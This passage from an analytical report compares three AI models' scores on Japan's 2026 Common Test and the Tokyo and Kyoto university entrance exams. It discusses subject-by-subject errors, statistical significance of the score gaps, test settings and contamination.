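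Comparing the models given equal time is more useful to a company that pays for computing or has customers waiting. For this, LifePrompt could have run each model at several levels of effort and plotted its overall average score against the time it took. A model that scored higher than the others at every length of time would be better for any user. If the curves crossed, the best choice would depend on how long the user could wait.

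### Endo's advice to companies

Based on the scores and times, LifePrompt's head, Endo, recommended OpenAI's model for financial and legal work, where precision is essential, according to Segye Ilbo. He recommended the Google and Anthropic models for tasks where speed matters, such as summarizing documents.

On this test, GPT-5.2 Thinking was the most precise and the slowest, while Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were close enough in score and time to group together. GPT-5.2 Thinking took 4 to 40 minutes longer per subject and lost 5.5 fewer marks on average, which is roughly one to seven minutes of waiting for each mark saved. Anyone who would need longer than that to find and fix a mistake is better off waiting, especially since they can do something else in the meantime.

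Using a school exam to predict how well a model will do office work is harder to justify. The Common Test has no tasks in corporate finance or contract law and does not ask candidates to write a summary. Most of its questions list the right answer among the options, whereas a lawyer has to notice what is missing from a contract. GPT-5.2 Thinking's wide lead on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office work, offers some support for the prediction, although its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 was slight in Artificial Analysis's version. A model that loses 3% of the marks on high-school questions also still needs someone to check its legal work.

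The advice on speed is weaker because it treats a choice of settings as a choice of AI provider. A customer that wants quick summaries could stay with OpenAI and use GPT-5.2 Instant or a lower effort setting. One that wants careful analysis could stay with Google or Anthropic and raise the effort setting. LifePrompt would have had to test those settings to know whether either customer would be worse off by not switching.

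Endo also has a commercial interest in how companies divide work among models. His slides for a Tokyo government education meeting, *AI時代の組織の形と身につけていくべき能力* (遠藤, 2025), describe LifePrompt's business as building AI agents for companies and organizing the data those agents use. They present the exam tests, which began in July 2023, as a measure of AI that most Japanese people can relate to, and as evidence that anyone can now cheaply hire a University of Tokyo-level mind. A client that uses three companies' models for different jobs probably needs more help from a firm like LifePrompt than one that uses a single company's.

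## Subject by subject: where the three models differed

Press reports give marks for all three models in only three subjects. Every model got full marks in Mathematics I and A and in Civics, Politics and Economics. In Geography, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 91, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 82 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 72.

### The published marks

Most of the marks below 100 come from Segye Ilbo's account of Nikkei's article. The table converts every mark to a scale of 100, and a dash means press reports give no mark. The last column repeats the official score rates of human candidates.

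| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics I and A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics II, B and C | 100 | – | – | 54.5 |
| Physics | – | 81 | – | 45.6 |
| Chemistry | 100 | – | – | 56.9 |
| Basic physics | 100 | – | – | 69.4 |
| Basic biology | – | 100 | 100 | 72.9 |
| Informatics I | 100 | – | – | 56.6 |
| Geography | 91 | 82 | 72 | 61.9 |
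| Japanese history | 97 | – | – | 62.3 |
| Civics, politics and economics | 100 | 100 | 100 | 63.6 |
| Japanese | 90 | – | – | 58.2 |
| English reading | 97 | – | – | 62.8 |

The full marks for Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 come from a single sentence in the South Korean coverage, according to which the two models "each" got full marks in Mathematics I and A, basic biology, and civics, politics and economics, among other subjects. The table follows the natural reading, that both models got full marks in all three. Either model may also have got full marks in subjects the sentence doesn't name.

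Six of GPT-5.2 Thinking's nine full marks appear in the table. The other three must be among physics, basic biology and the three subjects that press reports do not name. It lost marks in the remaining two of these five subjects, but no one reported how many. Its overall average of 96.9 means it lost about 46 marks over 15 subjects. Japanese, geography, Japanese history and English account for about 25 of them, so it lost roughly 20 more in the two unreported subjects. Kyodo News reports that Japanese was its worst subject, at 90%, so neither of the two can have been much lower than that. Both were therefore probably close to 90, which would mean GPT-5.2 Thinking had four relatively weak subjects, two more than Nikkei singled out.

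### Mathematics and science

Nikkei found all three models strong in science subjects. All three got full marks in Mathematics I and A, where the average candidate scored 47 and 82 was enough for the top 4%. GPT-5.2 Thinking also got full marks in Mathematics II, B and C, although ChatGPT did not in Toyo Keizai's separate trial. LifePrompt's head, Endo, credited the full marks in mathematics to improvements in how AI processes and reads material, according to Kyodo News.

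The features that make a paper hard for people often make little difference to a model. Extra length, for example, hurts people who run out of time but has little effect on a model that finishes early. Obunsha attributes the fall in human scores in 2026 mainly to four harder papers: Japanese, Informatics I, Mathematics I and A, and physics. GPT-5.2 Thinking got full marks in two of them.

GPT-5.2 Thinking got full marks in basic physics. Yoshida and colleagues note that the exam included a dialogue about radiation as well as the experiment with the cart and the magnets. To get every mark, the model had to find the peaks in a recording and the slope of a line, so it could interpret at least some kinds of diagram.

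Gemini 3.0 Pro's 81 in physics is harder to explain. It was the model's lowest published mark, although Gemini was otherwise strong in that subject area. Human candidates also found the paper very hard, and Gemini still scored 35 marks above their average. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored either 100 or about 90, so Gemini was either 19 or about 9 marks behind.

Press reports do not list the physics questions Gemini got wrong. Most items on the paper carry three to five marks, so losing 19 marks means roughly four to six wrong answers. Some of these may share a cause. In a typical physics question, students calculate a force, use it to find an acceleration, and use that to find a distance. A model that misreads the direction of an arrow in the diagram could get all three items wrong and lose perhaps 12 marks.

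Weak arithmetic is unlikely to explain the errors in Physics. Gemini 3.0 Pro got full marks in Mathematics I and A, and it had scored 95% on the much harder AIME without tools. In Physics, the candidate has to turn a drawing of springs, coils or gas containers into equations and decide which laws apply before calculating anything, a stage that school mathematics mostly lacks. An error there carries through to the answer even if every later calculation is right.

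Gemini finished physics with at least 40 of the 60 minutes left. Rechecking its answers might have caught a misread arrow, but would have helped less if Gemini had misunderstood the physics.

### Geography

Geography was the only subject in which a model scored fairly close to the human average. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 72, ten marks above that average, compared with a lead of about 33 points over the whole exam. GPT-5.2 Thinking beat the human average by 29 marks in geography and by 39 points overall. Relative to human candidates, GPT-5.2 Thinking did worse in geography than in Japanese, although its geography mark was one point higher.

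Most geography items carry three or four marks. GPT-5.2 Thinking probably got about three of them wrong, Gemini 3.0 Pro about five and Claude Opus 4.5 about eight.

According to Segye Ilbo, the models had trouble with color-coded maps of Japan's 47 prefectures and with questions that require using a graph and a map together. O.D. also reports errors on world maps. The common difficulty seems to have been matching irregular regions with their shades or labels.

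In an invented question of this type, a map shades the prefectures in four tones by the share of residents aged 65 or over, and marks three of them X, Y and Z. A graph beside it shows births and deaths per 1,000 residents as three unlabeled points, one for each marked prefecture. Candidates choose the option that matches all three points with the right letters.

Suppose X is Akita, in the north of the main island, and Y is Okinawa, the island chain in the far south. The candidate compares X's tone with the key and finds that X belongs to the oldest group. An old population has many deaths and few births, so X is the point on the graph that fits this pattern. Y has the palest tone, so its population is younger and it should be the point with the most births, which leaves the remaining point for Z.

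A candidate who recognizes the prefectures can also work from memory. Akita has the oldest population in Japan and Okinawa the highest birth rate, so someone who knows both facts can match the points without looking at the shading. A model can likewise use such knowledge to make up for difficulty reading images.

The item gives no partial credit. Three points and three letters can be matched in six ways, and each option gives a complete match. A model that misreads Y's tone as darker than it is may swap Y and Z, choose an option that gets only X right, and lose every mark for the item, even if its reasoning about births and deaths is correct.

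### Perception, knowledge or reasoning

The map errors could have come from misreading the image, not knowing enough geography, or drawing the wrong conclusion. Misreading is the most likely main cause, though it doesn't explain the whole ranking.

Many models process images in a way that handles small regions poorly. A common design divides a picture into small squares and converts each into a list of numbers, which the language model uses much as it uses words. Suppose a map of Japan's main islands is 500 pixels high on a scanned page. The islands stretch about 1,600 km from south to north, so each pixel covers about 3 km. Hokkaido, the largest prefecture, would be about 140 pixels wide, and Kagawa, the smallest, a little under 30.

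Squares of 14 or 16 pixels are common, so Kagawa would be only about two squares wide, and those squares would also include its borders and some of the sea. The list of numbers for such a square has to represent the gray of the prefecture, the black of the borders and the white of the water. The exam is in black and white, so the "colors" are tones of gray or patterns of lines and dots, and neighboring tones can be hard to tell apart at this size. A line graph is much easier to read because the line is continuous and its shape is visible from far fewer pixels.

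There is some evidence against missing knowledge as the main cause. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 97 in Japanese history and full marks in civics, politics and economics, which suggests extensive knowledge of Japan. But knowledge of economics and politics does not imply knowledge of which prefecture grows the most apples. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 11 percentage points below Gemini 3.0 Pro on Artificial Analysis's factual recall test, and some of its 28 lost marks could have come from gaps in its factual knowledge.

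Poor reasoning is the least likely explanation. Inferring a high death rate from an old population takes far simpler reasoning than a Common Test mathematics problem, which all three models could handle.

Misreading images and charts would explain the models' ranking in geography only in part. Claude Opus 4.5, which finished last, was probably the weakest of the three at interpreting images before the exam. Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5.2 Thinking had been about equal on images and charts, yet GPT-5.2 Thinking finished nine marks ahead. That gap is only about three questions, so it could be due to chance.

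Tools could also have contributed. GPT-5.1 did much better on the chart benchmark CharXiv when it could use Python, which lets a model crop an image and enlarge the part it needs. LifePrompt blocked web search, but press reports do not say whether it turned off Python. If GPT-5.2 Thinking could enlarge the maps, that would help explain its higher geography mark and longer answering times.

LifePrompt could separate the three causes by giving the models altered versions of the questions they missed. One version would replace the shaded map with a table listing each prefecture and its group. A model that then answers correctly had misread the map. A second version would ask only for the shade of each prefecture, which tests perception without geography. A third would remove the map and ask which prefecture has the oldest population. Each version is quick to write, and the results would be more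 useful than the geography mark to a company that wants a model to read sales maps or floor plans.

### Japanese, history and English

GPT-5.2 Thinking's lowest mark was 90 in Japanese, equal to 180 out of 200. This was still very good by human standards, as 171 was enough for the top 4% of candidates. Questions about the meaning of a passage usually carry five to eight marks each, so the model probably lost the 20 marks through three or four wrong answers.

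Press reports give no marks in Japanese for Gemini 3.0 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, so the ranking of the three models in that subject is unknown. Nikkei found that all three made noticeable mistakes in it. Segye Ilbo reports that Gemini struggled in physics and geography, and Claude in geography, so neither is likely to have done worse in Japanese than in those subjects.

Kyodo News reports Endo's explanation that ChatGPT still seemed unable to organize information written in Japanese adequately. This can't be the full explanation, because the history, civics and informatics papers are also in Japanese, and GPT-5.2 Thinking lost only three marks across the three. The difficulty must come from something particular to the Japanese paper.

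The type of question may be one reason. The paper has 110 marks for modern texts, including fiction, and 90 for classical Japanese and classical Chinese. Questions on fiction often ask why a character says or does something, and the wrong options are close to the right one. Suppose a girl who has just lost a race tells a friend she never liked running anyway. One option says she is relieved to be able to give it up, and another says she is hiding her disappointment. Her words support the first option, but if the story opened with her training before dawn every day, the second is right. A model that gives too much weight to what she says will choose the first option.

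Extra time is less useful in Japanese than in mathematics. A model can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in. It has no comparable check for its interpretation of a character's feelings, and rereading the passage may only produce the same interpretation. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took longest on mathematics and Japanese, and they got full marks in Mathematics I and A but made noticeable mistakes in Japanese.

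The other possibility is the layout. The Japanese paper runs vertically, from right to left, while the other papers run horizontally. Its classical Chinese passages also have small marks beside the characters that show Japanese readers what order to read them in. If LifePrompt entered the papers as images, as 황 reports it did in the spring, the models had to read both the vertical text and the marks from a picture of the page. Tests of other models on Japanese questions presented as images suggest that poor character recognition causes many of the failures, but that good recognition alone is not enough to answer correctly. Both explanations could be partly right.

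GPT-5.2 Thinking lost three marks in Japanese history, about one item. Recognizing a correct statement about the past is easier than writing one, and the models had more trouble with history when writing essays for the two universities in the spring. Its 97 in English is for the reading paper, while Segye Ilbo gives 96.5% for English as a whole. Neither subject can account for many of GPT-5.2 Thinking's lost marks. Without the other two models' marks, it is impossible to tell whether these subjects contributed to its lead.

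### How much a single subject counts

Each subject makes up one-fifteenth of the overall average. Claude Opus 4.5 finished 19 marks behind GPT-5.2 Thinking in geography, which lowered its average relative to GPT-5.2 Thinking's by

19 / 15 ≈ 1.3 points

Geography accounts for a little over a fifth of the total gap of about six points between them. Gemini 3.0 Pro's nine-mark deficit in geography comes to 0.6 points, and its deficit in physics comes to between 0.6 and 1.3. Together they account for at most about a third of GPT-5.2 Thinking's 5.5-point lead over Gemini.

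The rest of the lead came from subjects for which press reports do not give both models' marks. Gemini 3.0 Pro must have trailed by an average of five or six marks in the 11 subjects other than geography, physics and the two in which all three models got full marks. Claude Opus 4.5's average deficit outside geography was about the same. GPT-5.2 Thinking therefore came first mainly because of moderate leads in many subjects, and the low marks that made the news accounted for only a small part of its overall lead.

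Leaving geography out of the average shows which parts of the ranking depend on it:

| | All 15 subjects | Without geography |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 96.9 | 97.3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 91.4 | 92.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 91 | about 92.4 |

GPT-5.2 Thinking stays about five points ahead of both Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Its lead over Gemini totals more than 80 marks, so no single subject could have moved it out of first place. The order of the other two is much less certain. Press reports round Claude's average, so its score on the 14 subjects other than geography could be anywhere from 91.8 to 92.9, and most of that range is above Gemini's 92.1.

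## How much the gaps between the scores can show

GPT-5.2 Thinking's lead over Gemini 3.0 Pro is too large to put down to luck in the choice of questions, but the gap between Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 is far too small to rank them. Most gaps within a single subject are also small enough to be chance. These calculations only account for luck. If LifePrompt's settings suited one model better than another, that model would have the same advantage each time the test was repeated with those settings.

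### The overall averages

If the National Center had written different questions of the same difficulty, each model would have scored slightly higher or lower. The standard error estimates the typical size of that change. For a model that gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, it is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

and for the gap between two models it is

√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

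Two equally good models will differ by more than two standard errors about one time in 20.

The item-by-item breakdown by 旺文社 教育情報センター makes it possible to count the questions. The 12 subjects named in press reports have about 380 separately marked items. The other three subjects bring the total to somewhere between 440 and 480, depending on which they were. With 460 items, the standard error of the gap between GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3.0 Pro is

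√( 0.969 × 0.031/460 + 0.914 × 0.086/460 ) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 points

The 5.5-point lead is therefore about 3.6 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by that much about once in 3,000 exams. Rounding the number of questions up to 500 gives 3.7 standard errors, so the exact count hardly changes the result.

The table applies the same formula to the other overall gaps and to geography, which had 30 items.

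| Gap | Points | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall: GPT-5.2 Thinking over Gemini 3.0 Pro | 5.5 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Overall: GPT-5.2 Thinking over Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5.9 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Overall: Gemini 3.0 Pro over Claude Opus 4.5 | about 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Geography: GPT-5.2 Thinking over Gemini 3.0 Pro | 9 | 8.7 | 1.0 |
| Geography: Gemini 3.0 Pro over Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 10.8 | 0.9 |
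| Geography: GPT-5.2 Thinking over Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 | 9.7 | 2.0 |

Even if rounding hides a gap of 0.9 points between Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, that gap is only half a standard error. Detecting a true difference of 0.4 points by this method would take roughly 38,000 questions, or more than 80 exams of this size.

### Gaps in a single subject

A single subject has far fewer questions, so chance counts for much more. With 35 questions, a score of 90% has a standard error of

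√( 0.9 × 0.1/35 ) ≈ 0.051, or about five marks

GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 90 in Japanese, on a paper with 36 items. When two models both score around 90 on a paper of that length, the standard error of the gap between them is about seven marks. One would need to lead by about 14 marks before chance became an unlikely explanation.

In geography, neighboring models in the ranking may have been as little as one or two questions apart. The 19-mark gap between GPT-5.2 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 is about two standard errors, which makes it a borderline case. It also made the news because it was unusually wide. Three pairs of models in 15 subjects give 45 gaps, and about two of those would exceed two standard errors by chance even if the models were equally good. But Claude Opus 4.5 had already seemed weaker at interpreting images on benchmarks from 2025. Its low mark on the paper with the most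 maps fits that, so the weakness is probably real, although its size is very uncertain.

Gemini 3.0 Pro's 81 in physics is based on 22 items and has a standard error of more than eight marks. If GPT-5.2 Thinking scored about 90 there, its lead was less than one standard error of the difference between the two scores.

### Unequal marks, linked answers and a shared exam

The formula assumes that all questions are worth the same number of points, that all answers are independent, and that the two models answered different questions. None of this is true of the Common Test, but the corrections partly cancel each other out.

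Unequal marks give some items more influence than others. If item *i* carries *w*ᵢ marks, the paper is about as informative as one with

(Σ*w*ᵢ)² / Σ*w*ᵢ²

equally weighted items. Items in Japanese carried from two to eight marks, so its 36 items work like 33, and the standard error of a 90 rises from 5.0 to 5.3 marks. The overall average adds another distortion, because the 14 items of basic physics count as much as the 46 of Informatics I. Allowing for this lowers GPT-5.2 Thinking's lead over Gemini 3.0 Pro from 3.6 standard errors to about 3.3.

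Some links between answers are part of the marking. One question in English reading had four blanks, and candidates had to fill all four correctly to get its three marks. The count of 460 already treats such a group as one item. In Mathematics II, B and C, one answer counted only if the answer before it was also right. Many other links are informal, as in physics questions with several steps. If items come in groups of *m* and the correlation between results within a group is *r*, the standard error grows by a factor of

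√( 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* )

The main questions in these papers have about six items each. If we assume a correlation of 0.2 between results on items in the same question, the standard error grows by a factor of 1.4 and the lead falls to about 2.3 standard errors. A correlation above about 0.35 would bring the lead below two standard errors.

Having all three models sit the same exam works the other way. An item that both models got right, or both got wrong, cannot affect the gap between them, so only the items that one of them got right matter. If GPT-5.2 Thinking alone was right on *b* items and Gemini 3.0 Pro alone on *c*, the gap in standard errors is

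(*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

On 460 items, GPT-5.2 Thinking would have missed about 14 and Gemini 3.0 Pro about 40. If they missed none of the same items, *b* is 40 and *c* is 14, which gives 3.5. If Gemini 3.0 Pro also missed half of the items GPT-5.2 Thinking missed, the result is 4.1, and if it missed all of them, 5.1. Both models had trouble with maps and Japanese, so some overlap is likely.

GPT-5.2 Thinking's first place still holds after these corrections unless the links between answers were much stronger than assumed here. The corrections don't separate Gemini 3.0 Pro from Claude Opus 4.5. Even if 30 of the roughly 40 questions each model missed were the same, each would have missed about ten that the other got right, so the two counts would be nearly equal.

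### Repeating the same exam

The models could also score differently on a second attempt at the same questions. A single attempt doesn't show whether a model always gets a question wrong or gets it wrong only half the time.

The error rates still give an upper limit on how much the scores would typically vary between attempts, as long as errors within an attempt are independent. If GPT-5.2 Thinking missed the same 14 items every time, its score would not change. If it instead had a 3.1% chance of missing each item, its average would typically change by about 0.8 points between attempts. The same calculation gives 1.3 points for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The standard errors above already include this variation. A 5.5-point lead would very probably remain if the models took the exam again, but Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could easily finish in the opposite order.

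Full marks are much easier to lose by chance than a lead in the overall average. A model with a 99% chance of getting each item right has a 68% chance of full marks on the 39 items of Mathematics I and A, and a 41% chance of full marks on both main mathematics papers, which have about 89 items in total.

This makes it less surprising that ChatGPT-5.2 fell short of full marks when Toyo Keizai gave it the Common Test mathematics questions. The article, in which a University of Tokyo graduate student explains why it lost marks, contrasts this result with the AIME, on which OpenAI's best model at the time scored 87.3% in January 2025, 94.0% in November and 100% in December.

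LifePrompt gave full marks to GPT-5.2 Thinking, while Toyo Keizai calls its model only ChatGPT-5.2, which could mean Instant, Thinking or Pro. If the magazine used Instant, the two results do not conflict. They need not conflict even if it used Thinking, because a model that gets 99% of items right would miss at least one on the two papers more often than not. Giving the model the missed question 20 more times would show whether it consistently gets that question wrong or made a one-off error.

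Easy problems can produce similar disagreements. *ChatGPT gets an easy math problem wrong (I got it right)* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, describes the task of finding every set of digits for which ABCDE + BCDE + CDE + DE + E = 20320. The blogger found seven solutions by hand. ChatGPT missed some of them, but a paid version found all seven.

The United Nations University article *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* describes giving GPT-5 the equation 10.9 = x + 10.11 in Microsoft's office software. Two modes of the same product gave different results. Neither example was repeated enough times to separate the effect of the version from chance, but both are good reasons to record exactly which version and mode a tester used.

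### Settings that could favor one model

**Reasoning effort** is the most serious threat to the comparison, because the choice of version or setting can change which company leads. On Tier 4, the hardest level of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%, GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort scored 17%, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. OpenAI was 2 points behind Google with one version and 12 points ahead with another. Tier 4 had only 48 problems, so even the 12-point lead is only about 1.4 standard errors.

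GPT-5.2 Thinking took longer to answer in January, which suggests that any difference in effort favored OpenAI's model. LifePrompt would have to change the settings to remove any such advantage, because adding more questions or attempts would not remove it.

How a tester connects to a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that the group entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website after requests through the API, the connection that software uses, timed out. Time-outs are most likely to hurt the slowest model, which in January was GPT-5.2 Thinking, so they cannot explain its lead.

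**The prompt** could have favored OpenAI if LifePrompt had refined its wording mainly on ChatGPT, which had also come first in its 2024 test. But on a multiple-choice exam, the prompt mostly needs to specify the answer format. This is hardest in mathematics, where candidates enter each digit or minus sign in its own blank. All three models got full marks in Mathematics I and A, so the prompt evidently worked for all of them there.

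**Images instead of text** could explain part of Claude Opus 4.5's distance from GPT-5.2 Thinking, but not much of Gemini 3.0 Pro's.

Web search is unlikely to have helped GPT-5.2 Thinking win. If LifePrompt blocked it only for ChatGPT, the other two models scored lower even though they could look up the answers, which makes OpenAI's lead more impressive. But if only GPT-5.2 Thinking could use Python, the comparison was biased toward OpenAI.

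**Contamination** is very unlikely. Correct answers appear online within hours of the exam, but LifePrompt blocked web search and the models' training data ended in 2025. GPT-5.2 Thinking may have had a slight advantage in practice material because its training data ended seven months later than Gemini 3.0 Pro's. That data could have included the January 2025 Common Test, the first with Informatics I, and months of published commentary on it. Human candidates also practice on past papers. The extra material probably accounts for little of the lead, since Gemini 3.0 Pro could have learned from earlier years' exams.

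Testers can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on questions its developer has seen with its scores on questions the developer hasn't seen. OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 FrontierMath problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems available to OpenAI and 50% of the withheld ones, which is the opposite of the pattern leaked solutions would have produced.

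A newer model's training data may include the answers to the 2026 Common Test, so testers cannot assume that the questions are new to it.

### The ceiling effect

A test has a ceiling effect when its maximum score hides differences between the strongest candidates. GPT-5.2 Thinking got full marks in nine subjects, so its lead over another model in each was limited to the marks the other model lost. Over the whole exam, it beat Gemini 3.0 Pro's 91.4 by 5.5 points, when the largest possible lead was 8.6.

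All three models got full marks in Mathematics I and A, so their scores on that paper show little about how they differ. Its first main question ended with an item that only 2.68% of candidates got right, the lowest figure that 旺文社 教育情報センター found in any of 19 subjects. The paper also had five of the seven hardest items in those subjects. The items that best separated human candidates therefore did not separate the models, and close places in the ranking, such as second and third, depended on a few subjects like geography.

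Full marks on a short paper are also weak evidence of mastery. The standard error formula misleadingly gives zero for a score of 100%. Basic physics had 14 items, and a model with only an 81% chance of getting each one right would still get full marks about one time in 20. On Mathematics I and A, which had 39 items, a model would need a 93% chance per item to get full marks that often.

Harder tests can show differences between models that don't appear when scores are close to the maximum. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.2 Pro barely beat GPT-5.2 Thinking on GPQA Diamond, but on FrontierMath Tier 4 it scored 14 points higher than GPT-5.2 running at extra-high effort.

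The S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index can be used to estimate roughly how much the Common Test may have compressed GPT-5.2 Thinking's lead over Gemini 3.0 Pro. On that curve, two models that scored 96.9% and 91.4% on one exam would score about 63% and 37% on an exam where they averaged 50%. This assumes that easy and hard questions depend on the same ability. If Gemini 3.0 Pro lost most of its marks by misreading images, the gap might be much smaller on a harder exam with no images, or there might be none.

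The ceiling also makes progress look slower than it is. Segye Ilbo's *日 대입시험서 챗GPT 9과목 ‘만점’…제미나이 꺾었다* gives the scores of OpenAI's models on the exam as 66% in 2024, 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026. The yearly gain fell from 25 points to six, but the share of marks lost fell by about three-quarters in 2025 (from 34% to 9%) and by two-thirds in 2026 (from 9% to 3%).

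## February to April 2026: the written exams of Tokyo and Kyoto universities

Two groups gave AI models the University of Tokyo's 2026 second-stage exam and got nearly opposite rankings. Toshin, a chain of cram schools, ranked Claude first and GPT-5.2 last. In a later test by LifePrompt, Nikkei and Kawai Juku, GPT-5.2 Thinking came first in the sciences, with Claude well below the other two, but Gemini beat GPT-5.2 Thinking in the humanities. Toshin used newer versions of Claude and Gemini, and LifePrompt's totals included the Common Test, which helped GPT-5.2 Thinking.

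The University of Tokyo has three humanities tracks and three science tracks. Natural Sciences III, which leads mostly to medicine, is the hardest to enter. The second-stage exam is worth 440 marks, and the university adds the Common Test result, scaled to 110, for a total of 550.

| Second-stage paper | Humanities applicants | Science applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 120 | 80 |
| English | 120 | 120 |
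| Mathematics | 80 | 120 |
| Two history or geography papers | 60 each | – |
| Two science papers | – | 60 each |

Candidates write out proofs, calculations and essays, so a model has to explain its answer as well as find it. Markers can give partial marks for an incomplete answer.

### Toshin's test on the exam days

Applicants sat the exam on 25 and 26 February. Toshin's staff gave the questions to the models as soon as each day's exam ended, before answers could spread online, according to *2026年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破* (2026), a press release from the chain's parent company, Nagase. They used the newest versions available, which were Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both released that month, and GPT-5.2, released in December. They left out the Chinese model DeepSeek because its latest version was also from December and it had scored poorly in trials in 2025.

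The staff entered the questions as text and the diagrams and tables as images. Where a question had no character limit, they allowed 30 characters for each line of space on the answer sheet, so a four-line space had a limit of 120 characters. Toshin's teaching staff wrote model answers and a marking scheme the same day, then marked the AI models' answers, giving partial credit.

All three models scored at least 80% in both the humanities and the sciences. Claude Opus 4.6 came first in both, with almost 90%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Toshin puts the usual pass mark at about 60% of the combined total for the Common Test and the second-stage exam, so all three would have passed comfortably.

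By these figures, first and last place are less than ten percentage points apart, or less than 44 marks out of 440, and the gap could be much smaller. The repeated order is only weak evidence of a true ranking, since three equally good models would finish in the same order twice by chance one time in six. The actual chance is higher because applicants on both sides take the same English paper.

The models answered the history papers in one or two minutes and took less than 20 minutes for mathematics, for which science applicants have 150 minutes.

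Toshin sells AI-based practice courses and supplies schools with a system that helps teachers correct essays. High AI scores are good publicity for those products. The models' ranking matters less to its business, because Toshin says it wants to use models from several companies.

### The April test with the January models

LifePrompt, Nikkei and Kawai Juku published their results on 27 April. They tested the same three models as in January, although the April reports call Google's model Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The models worked from images of the question papers, again without web search, and Kawai Juku's teachers marked the written answers.

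The totals in the table include Common Test marks. The Tokyo totals are out of 550, and Kyoto University uses a different maximum for each faculty.

| | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, natural sciences | 503.59 | 496.54 | below 453.60 | 453.60 |
| Tokyo, humanities | 452 | about 460 | – | 434 |
| Kyoto, law | 771 | – | – | 734 |
| Kyoto, medicine | 1,176 | – | above the pass mark | 1,098 |

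The press reports do not give an exact total for Claude Opus 4.5. 황 reports that Claude scored below the year's best human score and more than 100 points above the pass mark in every Tokyo track. If the pass mark was about 60% of 550, or 330 points, Claude scored at least 430 in the sciences. Its total was therefore probably between 430 and 453, 50 to 74 points behind GPT-5.2 Thinking. The upper half of that range is more likely because the pass mark for Natural Sciences III is usually higher than for the other tracks.

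The Kyoto results are less complete. Asia Business Daily, summarizing Nikkei's article, reports that OpenAI's model beat the best human candidate in every faculty at both universities, and that Anthropic's passed Kyoto's medical exam. VietNamNet's *ChatGPT vượt điểm thí sinh thật trong kỳ thi đầu vào* reports that all three models beat every human candidate at Kyoto. This is doubtful for Claude, which fell up to 24 points short of the top human score in Tokyo's sciences. VietNamNet may have extended OpenAI's result to the other two. The press reports do not give Gemini's Kyoto totals, though it got full marks in the mathematics paper for science applicants.

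GPT-5.2 Thinking beat the best human by the widest margins in the sciences. Its total was 11% higher in Tokyo's natural sciences and 7% higher in Kyoto medicine, compared with 5% in Kyoto law and 4% in Tokyo's humanities.

Mathematics accounts for much of that advantage. In 2025 OpenAI's o1 scored 38 out of 120 on Tokyo's mathematics paper for science applicants, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026). GPT-5.2 Thinking scored the full 120. With o1's mathematics mark, its total would have been about 422, which would still have been a likely pass but 32 points below the best human score.

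Satoshi Kurihara, who heads the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, argued in The Straits Times that people and AI should not compete on the same terms, because AI is so good at absorbing existing data. This is a fair objection to treating the models as better students than the human candidates, but it doesn't affect a comparison between the models.

### Strengths by subject

Gaps within subjects were much wider in the April test than in the January one. The table gives the published results as percentages of the available marks.

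| Paper | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo mathematics (science) | 100 | 100 | – |
| Tokyo mathematics (humanities) | 100 | 100 | – |
| Tokyo physics | over 90 | – | 100 |
| Tokyo chemistry | over 90 | – | – |
| Tokyo English | about 90 | – | – |
| Tokyo world history | 25 | 80 | – |
| Tokyo Japanese history | – | 70 | highest of the three |
| Kyoto mathematics (science) | 100 | 100 | – |
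| Kyoto mathematics (humanities) | 100 | – | – |
| Kyoto chemistry | 100 | – | – |

Claude Opus 4.5's full marks in physics are surprising, given its apparent weakness with images. It evidently read the diagrams well enough, either because they were simple or because the accompanying text described them in enough detail for Claude to work out the rest.

GPT-5.2 Thinking's weakest published result was in world history, where it scored 15 out of 60. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 80%, or 48, which put it 33 marks ahead on that paper but only about eight points ahead on the whole humanities exam. If LifePrompt counted world history as one of the two history or geography papers, GPT-5.2 Thinking must have outscored Gemini by about 25 points elsewhere, including about six from the Common Test, and a world history score of 24 would have put it ahead overall. Gemini's overall lead is therefore weak evidence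 that it is better at humanities subjects in general.

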